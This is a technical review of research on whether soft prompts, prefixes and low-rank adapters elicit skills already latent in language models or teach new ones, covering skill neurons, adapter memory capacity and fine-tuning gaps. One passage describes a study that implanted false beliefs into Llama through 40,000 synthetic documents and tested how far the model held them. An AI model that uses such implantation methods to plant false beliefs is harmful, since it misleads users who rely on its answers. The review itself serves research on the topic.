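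Some ordinary words already seem to work this way. The team gave several open models three solved examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially, more than a written description of the rule did. The rarer word "XNOR", for the opposite operation, did not help. A word apparently triggers a procedure only if the model learned to associate the two during pretraining.

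For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on seven operations on strings of digits:

- sorting in ascending or descending order
- adding 1 to each digit or subtracting 1
- reversing the string
- replacing odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0
- copying the string unchanged

The training included chains of up to three operations. The team then froze the model and trained skill tokens for two more operations on 100,000 examples each. One, "shift", moves the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247. The other, "inverse parity", replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

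The tokens had 17,920 trained parameters and reached near-perfect accuracy on combinations like those in their training data. They also worked fairly well when paired with a known operation that the team had left out of that data, averaging 85% for inverse parity and 72% for shift. LoRA, with about 2.9 million parameters, did worst on the unseen pairs. The team trained the two new tokens separately, but when one request used both, the model did much better than it did with up to 100 worked examples of each operation in the prompt.

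Inverse parity was hardly new to the model. Adding 1 to a digit (with 9 becoming 0) turns odd into even and even into odd, so adding 1 and then applying ordinary parity gives inverse parity. For example, 472 becomes 583 and then 101. The model had already practiced both operations and learned to chain operations. The token may only stand for that chain, much as a prefix brought out "sort, then add 1" in the smaller models.

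Shift, which moves only the last digit to the front, is a better candidate. Among the seven operations, only copying and reversing rearrange digits by position alone, and no sequence of those two produces a shift. But the model went through general pretraining before it learned any of the seven, and that pretraining probably included similar manipulations of text. Berthon and colleagues themselves say that the target task has to stay reasonably close to what the model was pretrained on.

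They also trained tokens for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been poor at writing short texts to illustrate them. After training on 300 examples for each form, the model could use either one, or both in the same text. The prompts already included a definition and an example of each form, and both names are standard textbook terms, so the training most likely made the model more reliable at something it partly knew.

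### How far the argument reaches

When a short soft prompt or prefix makes an ordinary pretrained model perform a task, the best explanation is that the frozen weights already held the skill, or parts that the model could combine into it. The trained vectors can select and combine existing computations, but there is no good evidence yet that they can build a new one in such a model. Part of this limit has been proved for a single attention layer. For deep models, the evidence for it is small experiments and the fact that the known counterexamples are so specialized.

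The longer a soft prompt or prefix is, the less its success suggests that the skill was latent, because a long enough prompt can encode the task itself. This reasoning also does not transfer to low-rank adapters. A rank-1 adapter learned to count copies, while a prefix of the same size failed completely, so a successful LoRA update is weaker evidence of a latent skill than an equally small successful prefix.

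## Skill neurons in frozen models

If a soft prompt elicits a skill from frozen weights, the model should already contain some trace of that skill. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for such traces in RoBERTa-Base by training soft prompts for seven classification tasks. On most of the tasks, they found individual feed-forward neurons whose activity predicted the correct label nearly as often as the whole model did. They concluded that pretraining had most likely produced these "skill neurons".

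### Scoring a neuron

The method for a task with two labels has four steps:

1. Train a soft prompt on the task. Wang and colleagues used 127 vectors.
2. Run the training sentences through the model and record each neuron's activation at each prompt position. RoBERTa's attention reads in both directions, so these activations depend on the sentence that follows the prompt.
3. Average the activations over the training sentences. This average, ā, is the neuron's threshold at that position.
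4. On held-out sentences, treat an activation above the threshold as a prediction of label 1 and any other as a prediction of label 0. Count how often the prediction is correct.

For neuron N at prompt position p, with a(N, p, x) as the activation on sentence x and y as its label, the score is

Acc(N, p) = share of held-out sentences where [a(N, p, x) > ā(N, p)] = y

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

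The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The second line lets neurons that reliably become less active for label 1 score well too. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 0.5 on movie reviews, and its activations on five new reviews are as follows.

| Activation | Predicted label | Actual label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| 0.6 | Positive | Positive | Yes |
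| 0.7 | Positive | Negative | No |
| 0.3 | Negative | Negative | Yes |
| 0.1 | Negative | Negative | Yes |

The neuron is right four times out of five, so it scores 0.8. One with the opposite pattern would be right once and also score 0.8. Wang and colleagues trained five prompts per task from different random starts, took each neuron's score at its best position in each prompt, and averaged the five scores. For tasks with three labels, they split the task into two yes-or-no questions and fitted a small classifier to the best neuron for each.

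### How much one neuron gives away

The table compares the whole model's accuracy with that of its best neurons. The last two columns show the results of the same search with random vectors as the prompt, first in the pretrained model and then in a network with random weights.

| Task | Whole model, trained prompt | Best neurons, trained prompt | Best neurons, random prompt | Best neurons, random network |
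|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, movie sentences (SST-2) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment, full reviews (IMDB) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| Sentiment, tweets (three labels) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three labels) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
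| News topics (AG News) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% |

On every task except tweets, the best neurons came within about two points of the whole model. The two topic tasks were easy because the team kept only two very different topics from each, business and sports in one and companies and athletes in the other.

A neuron's activation can predict the label even if the model doesn't rely on that neuron, so Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the neurons' activations. Accuracy fell much further when they started with the highest-scoring neurons than when they chose neurons at random. Adding noise to the top neurons for movie reviews also lowered accuracy on tweets more than adding it to random neurons did, which suggests that the sentiment tasks share neurons.

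They also tried the reverse, leaving only the top 2% of neurons active in the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers. They fixed the others at their average activations and trained prompts on the resulting model. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.6% on full reviews and from 76.8% to 70.0% on MNLI. A small set of neurons was therefore enough to keep most of the accuracy, although the attention parts and the bottom three layers were still intact.

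### The case for a pretraining origin

Prompt tuning leaves a neuron's weights as pretraining set them, but the neuron's activation also depends on the prompt, so the trained prompt might be what makes it track the label. The random prompts test this. On movie sentences, the best neuron reached 78.1% with a random prompt, far above the 52.8% from the random network, so pretraining had clearly produced a neuron that responds to sentiment even without a trained prompt.

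The evidence is much weaker for MNLI, where the best neurons reached only 39.8% with random prompts and 40.5% with a human-written prompt, compared with 74.7% after prompt tuning. The trained prompt may have combined existing computations to produce the distinction, or it may only have made an existing distinction visible at the prompt positions. On tweets, the pretrained model did no better than the random network, whose score was the same in all five trials, as would happen if the classifier always chose the most common label.

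In a second test, which they consider stronger, Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa with Houlsby-style inserted modules and with BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms (constants added to each layer's sums). Both methods leave the neurons' weights frozen. Disturbing the neurons found with soft prompts also damaged these models more than disturbing random neurons did. Soft prompts, inserted modules and BitFit therefore depend on some of the same pretrained neurons.

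However, a neuron is not necessarily specific to a task just because switching it off harms performance on that task. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for "keystone neurons" that are highly active on every kind of task, counting each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. They found 90 among about 1.2 million in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Switching these off reduced the model's scores to zero in general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual mathematics and programming, while switching off 90 random neurons changed little. Researchers who tested only mathematics could have mistaken them for mathematics neurons. Wang and colleagues' comparisons between tasks provide some evidence of specificity, because neurons from the same type of task mattered more than neurons from other types.

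### Replication and adversarial data

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search on RoBERTa-Base and T5-Base (223 million parameters). Their tasks were paraphrase detection, sentiment analysis, ethical judgment and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Both models had a few highly predictive neurons for each task, mostly in the upper layers. Setting the most predictive 1 to 15% of neurons to zero reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

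Prompts trained on one dataset usually worked on others of the same type, even when the text came from a different source. They failed on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model while keeping their meaning, for instance with typos or synonyms.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | 87.1% | 37.2% | 88.7% | 59.2% |
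| Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.4% | 45.1% | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| Sentiment, movie sentences | 98.7% | 45.3% | 94.0% | 45.4% |

In T5, the neurons that predicted labels on ordinary data also tended to do so on adversarial data, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.84. In RoBERTa, the correlations were close to zero. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on altered inputs. T5 had an advantage, though, because the adversarial examples were designed to fool RoBERTa and its relative BERT.

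On the adversarial data, nearly all neurons scored higher than the model. This is partly because the neuron score cannot fall below 50%, but the pattern remained when Ackermann and Ohmer used plain accuracy. They suggest that the neurons may not encode the skill at all, or that the model may not use them when it answers. Either way, finding a neuron that predicts the label is not enough to show that the model can do the task.

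### A small location can hold new content

Even in full fine-tuning, the changes that matter may be few. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base on 13 classification tasks and then copied a small selection of the new weights back into the base model:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

Here γ is a mask with 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for each weight to leave alone, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask was chosen by searching for the one that performed best on the task. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered roughly 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy on most tasks. With the larger training sets, average accuracy fell from 92.0% with full fine-tuning to 91.3% with only the selected weights copied on single-sentence tasks, and from 84.3% to 80.9%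 on two-sentence tasks.

In one model fine-tuned on eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped. Copying the weights for one task helped only with that task and a few similar ones.

This result doesn't establish that the skills were latent, because the copied values come from fine-tuning. At 32 bits each, 8,500 weights can hold 272,000 bits. The mask also carries information, because the team used the task's data to choose it, and specifying which 8,500 of the 85 million weights to copy can take up to about 125,000 bits. That is ample room for new content in a task with two or three labels, although the graft also depends on what the other 99.99% of the weights learned in pretraining.

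Whether a skill is concentrated in a few weights or spread across many also depends on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues found small grafts after fine-tuning with plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning on single tasks with AdamW, a widely used alternative, they found small grafts only when they added a penalty on the total change in the weights. A successful graft also does not show that resetting those few weights would remove the skill from the fine-tuned model, since the other changed weights might also support it.

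The place where training raises a mathematics score need not be where the model stores mathematics. Ji and colleagues trained only the weights of the keystone neurons, which serve every kind of task, on 10,000 mathematics examples. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, training 42 of these neurons raised GSM8K accuracy from 29.3% to 50.3%, compared with 45.0% after full fine-tuning. The advantage over full fine-tuning is less certain, because both methods used the same training settings, and full fine-tuning lowered mathematics performance in the 8-billion-parameter model.

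### The difference between a feature and a skill

A feature is information that can be read from a model's internal activity, such as whether a review is positive. A skill also requires a procedure that uses this information to produce correct answers. For example, a model that cannot translate French might still have a neuron that responds to French text.

In a simple classification task, if one neuron already separates positive from negative reviews, tuning only has to connect high activity to one answer and low activity to the other. That choice takes a single bit, so the tuning elicits an existing skill. Wang and colleagues tested only simple classification tasks, so their results are good evidence about labeling text but poor evidence about writing a program or solving an equation.

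Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model. Adding this direction to the activity of a version fine-tuned for reasoning made that version backtrack (abandon a line of reasoning and try another), but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation rather than learning a new capability from scratch. However, fine-tuning must have changed how the model responds to the direction, so the direction's presence in the base model does not show that the whole behavior was latent.

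A neuron that predicts a model's performance can track a shortcut rather than the skill itself. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the original method to a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model by correlating neurons with other measures, including the model's loss on each question. On multiple-choice arithmetic, this picked out a neuron that predicts when the model will do well but marks multiplication problems whose answer can be found from the last digit alone. For instance, 56,510 × 52,373 must end in 0, which may rule out every other choice. The results are correlations, and Zhao and colleagues left causal tests for later work.

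### Task neurons in current models

Later work still finds small sets of neurons tied to particular tasks. Leng and Xiong (2025) report in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* that the more such neurons two tasks share, the better training on one generalizes to the other. Later evidence has been less favorable to the claim that a search can identify the specific neurons responsible for a task.

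Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined neurons that predict when Gemma 3 4B will give false answers. Switching off nine of them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets were strongly correlated with neurons the search had not selected, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. Wang and colleagues scored each neuron separately instead of selecting a few jointly, so this instability may not fully apply to their results.

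In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared how well neurons predict a task with how much they affect it in five Qwen and Gemma models. The models had to copy a website's name or internet address from the prompt, and a "neuron" was one number in an attention head's output. In four of the five models, the neuron that best predicted whether the prompt involved such a record was not the one whose removal did the most harm. On records from a new source, detectors built on one neuron did worse than chance in three models, while detectors built on whole heads remained accurate in all five.

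Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how the base model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". About 200 feed-forward neurons accounted for almost all of the behavior. In the instruction-tuned version, they also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. One small set of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. The agreement circuit is better evidence of a latent skill than a predictive neuron is, because it shows a procedure the model uses before any fine-tuning.

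## How much new information an adapter can store

A small update clearly teaches a model something when it stores content the base model cannot have held, such as a random string or an invented fact. Low-rank adapters can do this, storing roughly 2 to 3 bits per trained parameter, so it is wrong to claim in general that a tiny update cannot carry new information. This does not show that ordinary fine-tuning uses this capacity to teach new skills, because a model can recite a fact without being able to reason with it, and a skill has to work on inputs the model has never seen.

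### Measuring storage with random strings

A model can get better at predicting a real sentence either by memorizing it or by learning more about the language. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization alone by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn. They estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

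Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied this method to adapters on frozen models. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. For each sequence, they compute

memorized bits = max(0, 704 − ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of bits the adapted model needs to encode the sequence, which is the sum of its losses on the 64 tokens. If the model needs only 100 bits, the adapter has stored 604. Tan and colleagues add up the memorized bits over the whole training set and try several sizes of training set. The total stops growing once the data exceed what the adapter can hold, and they take the largest total as the adapter's capacity. On random sequences left out of training, the average was below 0.25 bits in every run, so the stored bits were specific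 to the training data.

Most of the measurements used a GPT-style model with only 2.2 million parameters, which made it practical to train for 256,000 steps.

| What was trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
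| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Capacity depends on the type of adapter as well as its parameter count. With about 37,000 parameters each, the feed-forward adapter stored 50% more than the attention adapter, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B it stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because a feed-forward adapter changes the vector at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. The soft prompt held only about 6,900 bits in total, or ten sequences' worth, which fits the earlier evidence that the frozen model can make only limited use of a soft prompt.

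On larger models, rank-1 adapters on all matrices reached 2.53 bits per parameter with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.00 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. On three older Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, they reached only 0.73 to 1.32. Tan and colleagues did not test any model with more than 1.5 billion parameters.

The true capacities are probably higher than these figures. On the small model, the last doubling of training time still raised the measured capacity by 2 to 7%, and the runs on larger models were much shorter. An adapter trained with a different optimizer or schedule might also store more. The measure also misses some of what an adapter learns. A pretrained model has learned to predict ordinary text, so it starts out worse than chance on random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode each 704-bit sequence, and an adapter had to remove the extra 364 bits before the measure counted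 anything. Some runs on large datasets therefore scored zero, although the adapter may have learned part of every sequence.

Even at 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix of a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters, could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. At the same rate, the 4.7 million parameters that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 could hold about 1.2 megabytes, an eighth of their size on disk. The real figure may be lower because all of those parameters were in attention matrices, but 1.2 megabytes is more than the plain text of a typical novel.

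### Storage without pretraining

Tan and colleagues found that an adapter can store at least as much on a frozen network with random weights as on a pretrained one of the same design, once the networks' outputs can be rescaled. If adapters could only bring out what pretraining had left in a model, they should store almost nothing on the random network. In the team's first test, a rank-16 adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.80 on the pretrained one. But the random network's output numbers were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. When the team added a single trained number to each network to scale its outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

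Pretraining therefore did not increase the adapter's capacity to store random strings. An earlier experiment in *Memorization for Good* (2023) seemed to show the opposite. A pretrained GPT-2 memorized random orderings of bytes with only 1,000 trained parameters, while a GPT-2 with random weights could not do so efficiently. A fixed output scale might explain that difference too.

### Storing facts

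Allen-Zhu and Li obtained their figure of 2 bits per parameter by training whole networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates and employers. The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits, and stored 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures. Adapters store a similar amount per parameter, but the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. An adapter trained on random strings only has to reproduce them, whereas those networks could also use the facts to answer questions and, after some fine-tuning, to perform tasks such as comparing two people's birthdays.

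*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) added facts to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by training rank-1 adapters on its feed-forward matrices. The training sets contained between 1 and 3,000 facts that the model had never given correctly. The adapters learned practically all of the facts in sets of up to 500, and 98% of the facts in the set of 3,000. When the training data also included ten facts the model already knew for each new one, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same ten passes through the data.

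These adapters had enough room for the facts they failed to learn. They have about 1.8 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter they could hold more than 1,000 bits per fact, while a short answer might need 20. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the lower score to slower training.

The damage to existing knowledge did not rise steadily with the number of new facts either. The model became less reliable on 5% of the test questions after learning one fact, 25% after ten, 15% after 50 and 24% after 3,000. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times in a test of about 21,000 questions, each asked in ten ways. The original model declined to answer 15% of the time, but most of the trained versions almost never did.

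Adapters have limited capacity. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained them on invented phone books and found that accuracy fell as the books grew, with low-rank adapters failing first. They also found that low ranks stored the most per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose from rank 1 to rank 16, but the two teams measured storage differently. Back and colleagues tested ranks up to 1,024 and looked for the largest phone book an adapter could learn to a set accuracy, while Tan and colleagues also counted sequences learned only in part.

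### Slow learning and false answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, so their results do not depend on any limit of adapters. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if no answer was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions, varying the mix of known and unknown facts.

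The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned them all. But in the version trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the base model reliably got right fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8%.

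Gekhman and colleagues take the slow learning as support for the view that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better. The difference in speed fits this view, since known facts would need only eliciting, while unknown ones would need teaching. But the model did eventually learn the unknown facts, so the experiment shows that teaching facts this way is possible, though slow and harmful.

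They suspected that the model gave false answers because training on unknown facts had taught it to answer whether or not it had the knowledge. A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), points to a different cause. The researchers taught models which countries a million invented places belonged to. When the places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real names, accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 points. When the names were random codes, it fell by no more than 4 points, although the model learned the new facts completely in both cases. A habit of guessing or a shortage of space should have done similar harm in both. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts overwrite old ones when the names in them have similar internal representations.

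Switching to LoRA did not prevent the loss of known facts at any rank tested. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities worked much better. In the main experiment, the penalty cut this loss from about 15 points to 2 and barely affected how well the model learned new facts.

### From reciting a fact to using it

Back and colleagues' tests on long texts show that a model can recall information and still use it poorly. On multiple-choice questions about long passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% without access to the text, 42% with an adapter trained on it and 70% with the text in the prompt. The form of the training data also matters. On questions about recent research papers, training on question-and-answer pairs written from the papers produced nearly twice the score of training on the raw text.

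In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a fact can be implanted in a model. They checked whether the model applied the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity on true statements. For their main method, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. They then mixed these with ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture.

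One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, where the temperature matters only indirectly. Across 24 claims, the trained models generally applied the false fact in such tasks. They usually maintained it when told they had been trained on something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. A persuasive prompt also made the original model apply the claims, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise reports that false facts in a prompt resist challenge less well than those trained in through documents.

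Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A classifier trained on a smaller model's internal activity distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements. It failed on the most plausible falsehoods, which suggests that training can store a plausible claim in much the same form as a fact from pretraining.

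Document variety most clearly separated recall from use. With 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions about the claim, but varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim elsewhere. Adapter size mattered less. A rank-1 adapter did poorly after one pass through the data but produced strong results after ten, so a very small update can store a fact deeply if training is long enough.

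When such a model writes oven code with the wrong temperature, the temperature comes from the adapter, but Llama could already write the code. The result shows that training can connect a new fact to latent skills, which is more than recall but less than teaching a new skill.

### What storage says about skills

An adapter that can store megabytes of random data can also store many compact procedures, so limited capacity is a poor reason to conclude that a skill was latent. But enough capacity doesn't mean that training would find such a procedure, or that it did so in a particular case.

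Tan and colleagues used a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to measure how much a gain in skill depends on stored answers. After training on 2,000 three-digit additions, the model's accuracy on new additions rose from 77% to about 95%. The adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples, or about 0.1 bits per example, although its 2.2 million parameters could have held millions of bits. The improvement did not come from memorized answers. The model had most of the skill before training, and Tan and colleagues describe the training as mainly adjusting the answer format and fixing errors.

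An adapter of the same design did store arbitrary content when the training answers contained it. In a separate task, the team added random eight-digit identifiers to the training data, each containing 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared in one training example and 23.8 bits of one that appeared in 16. Reinforcement learning on the same task stored none.

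Kaplan and colleagues separated learning a task from storing facts by choosing which weights to train. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an equal mixture of known and unknown facts. When they trained only the feed-forward weights, the model learned 94% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set ended at 78%. When they trained only the attention weights, the model learned the question-and-answer format and got 95% of the known training facts right, but learned only 1% of the unknown ones. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set stayed at 93%.

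## Code and mathematics: where low-rank adapters fall behind

On code and mathematics, low-rank adapters can fall behind full fine-tuning before the training data exceeds what they can store, so storage is not the only limit. Training settings, capacity and the kind of data each explain part of the gap. None of these shows whether a skill was latent, so the gap does not establish that adapters only elicit skills while full fine-tuning also teaches them.

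### Two subjects, two kinds of training

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B either with full fine-tuning or with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every matrix. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction tuning, they used about 110,000 programming requests with answers (73 million tokens) or 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions (103 million tokens).

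They tested mathematics on GSM8K and programming on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks in which the model's program must pass every supplied test. The table shows scores after 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining or four passes through the instruction data.

| Method | Code, pretraining | Code, instructions | Mathematics, pretraining | Mathematics, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
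| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 35.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 41.7% | 16.3% | 62.4% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 49.8% | 20.2% | 62.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 47.0% | 29.3% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, no adapter caught up with full fine-tuning. The rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens of code to reach roughly the 21.8% that full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion. The final difference of 3.9 points is only about six HumanEval problems. Full fine-tuning led at all eight measured points, but these measurements share most of a single training run, so they are not independent.

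The gap was wider in mathematics. The base model solved 14.5% of GSM8K problems. Training on the web pages added about 15 points with full fine-tuning, about 6 with the rank-256 adapter, and little more than 1 with the rank-16 adapter.

With instruction tuning, by contrast, the rank-256 adapter peaked at 49.8% on code, about the same as full fine-tuning, which peaked at 49.7% after eight passes. Adapters with the smaller ranks that most engineers use stayed well behind. On mathematics, even a rank-64 adapter came within two points of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is, so a smaller change is enough. Many of the training problems were also reworded versions of GSM8K's own training problems, which made them similar to the test problems.

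On a broader mixture of 326,000 chat, reasoning, science and coding examples, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning. Even rank-16 adapters matched it in conversation quality, although that test had only 80 questions. Adapters usually did best after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning did best after two.

### How much of the gap comes from training settings

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab replied with supervised experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. The lab searched for the best learning rate in every condition and measured prediction error instead of problems solved. On instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved at nearly the same rate. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve for a while and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks. They kept improving after that point, but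 each further step helped less.

The lab found this parity only under certain conditions, one of which was that the adapters covered the feed-forward matrices. Adapters on attention alone did worse, and adding them to feed-forward adapters brought no further benefit. Biderman and colleagues had also found that most of the gain came from the feed-forward matrices. They adapted every matrix in their main experiments, however, so the choice of matrices cannot explain the gap they found.

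The learning rate might explain some of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found a similar difference in their instruction-tuning experiments and set the rates accordingly, but in continued pretraining on code they used the same rate for both methods. If the tenfold rule holds there too, their adapters learned more slowly than they could have. In continued pretraining on mathematics, the adapters' rate was four times that of full fine-tuning and they still fell far behind, so the learning rate is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

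Adapters also tolerate a poorly chosen learning rate less well than full fine-tuning does. In Biderman and colleagues' searches, no learning rate except the best one brought LoRA to 90% of its top score, while full fine-tuning had two or three acceptable alternatives. The factor of ten is only a rule of thumb, because the best rate also depends on the adapter's initialization and scaling, as *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows.

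Large batches, in which the model processes many examples before each update, can put adapters at a further disadvantage. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and that a higher rank did not help. The lab suspects that training the product BA is harder than training the matrix W directly. With batches of 32, the gap was small and shrank over time. Biderman and colleagues used batches of 192 in most experiments and 768 for mathematics instructions. However, *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that LoRA can use larger batches without losing accuracy when it has more data.

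Adapters do not always do worse than full training in continued pretraining, either. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on newer text, then tested it on questions about events before and after its original cutoff. The lowest-rank adapters did slightly worse than full training, while higher-rank ones matched or slightly exceeded it. The gap that Biderman and colleagues found may therefore depend on the subject and the amount of text.

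### Adapters that fell behind with room to spare

Rough arithmetic can show whether an adapter has enough capacity for a dataset. Adapting every matrix in Llama 2 7B takes about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, and the storage experiments described earlier give a capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab puts a language model's typical loss at about 1 bit per token, so memorizing a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token, no matter how many times the model trains on it.

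| Rank | Trained parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits |

By this estimate, the code corpus holds up to 20 billion bits, about 15 times what the rank-256 adapter can store, so it makes sense that the adapter had fallen behind by the end. But full fine-tuning already led 17.2% to 14.3% after 1 billion tokens, when the data would still have fit in the adapter.

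The code instructions are a clearer exception, because limited storage cannot fully explain the adapters' lower scores. The instructions contain about 73 million bits, slightly less than the rank-16 adapter can store, yet that adapter scored 14 points below the best rank-256 result. The rank-64 adapter could store more than four times as much as the instructions contain, and it scored 8 points below. The adapters also need to store less than 73 million bits, because a model can write new programs without memorizing its training answers.

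Adapters may not use their full capacity in an ordinary training run. Tan and colleagues measured about 2 bits per parameter only after training on the same random strings for a very long time, while these adapters made a few passes through varied programs. Donoway and colleagues observed thresholds of about 1 bit per parameter for teaching and 0.01 to 0.1 bits for eliciting, which also support this explanation.

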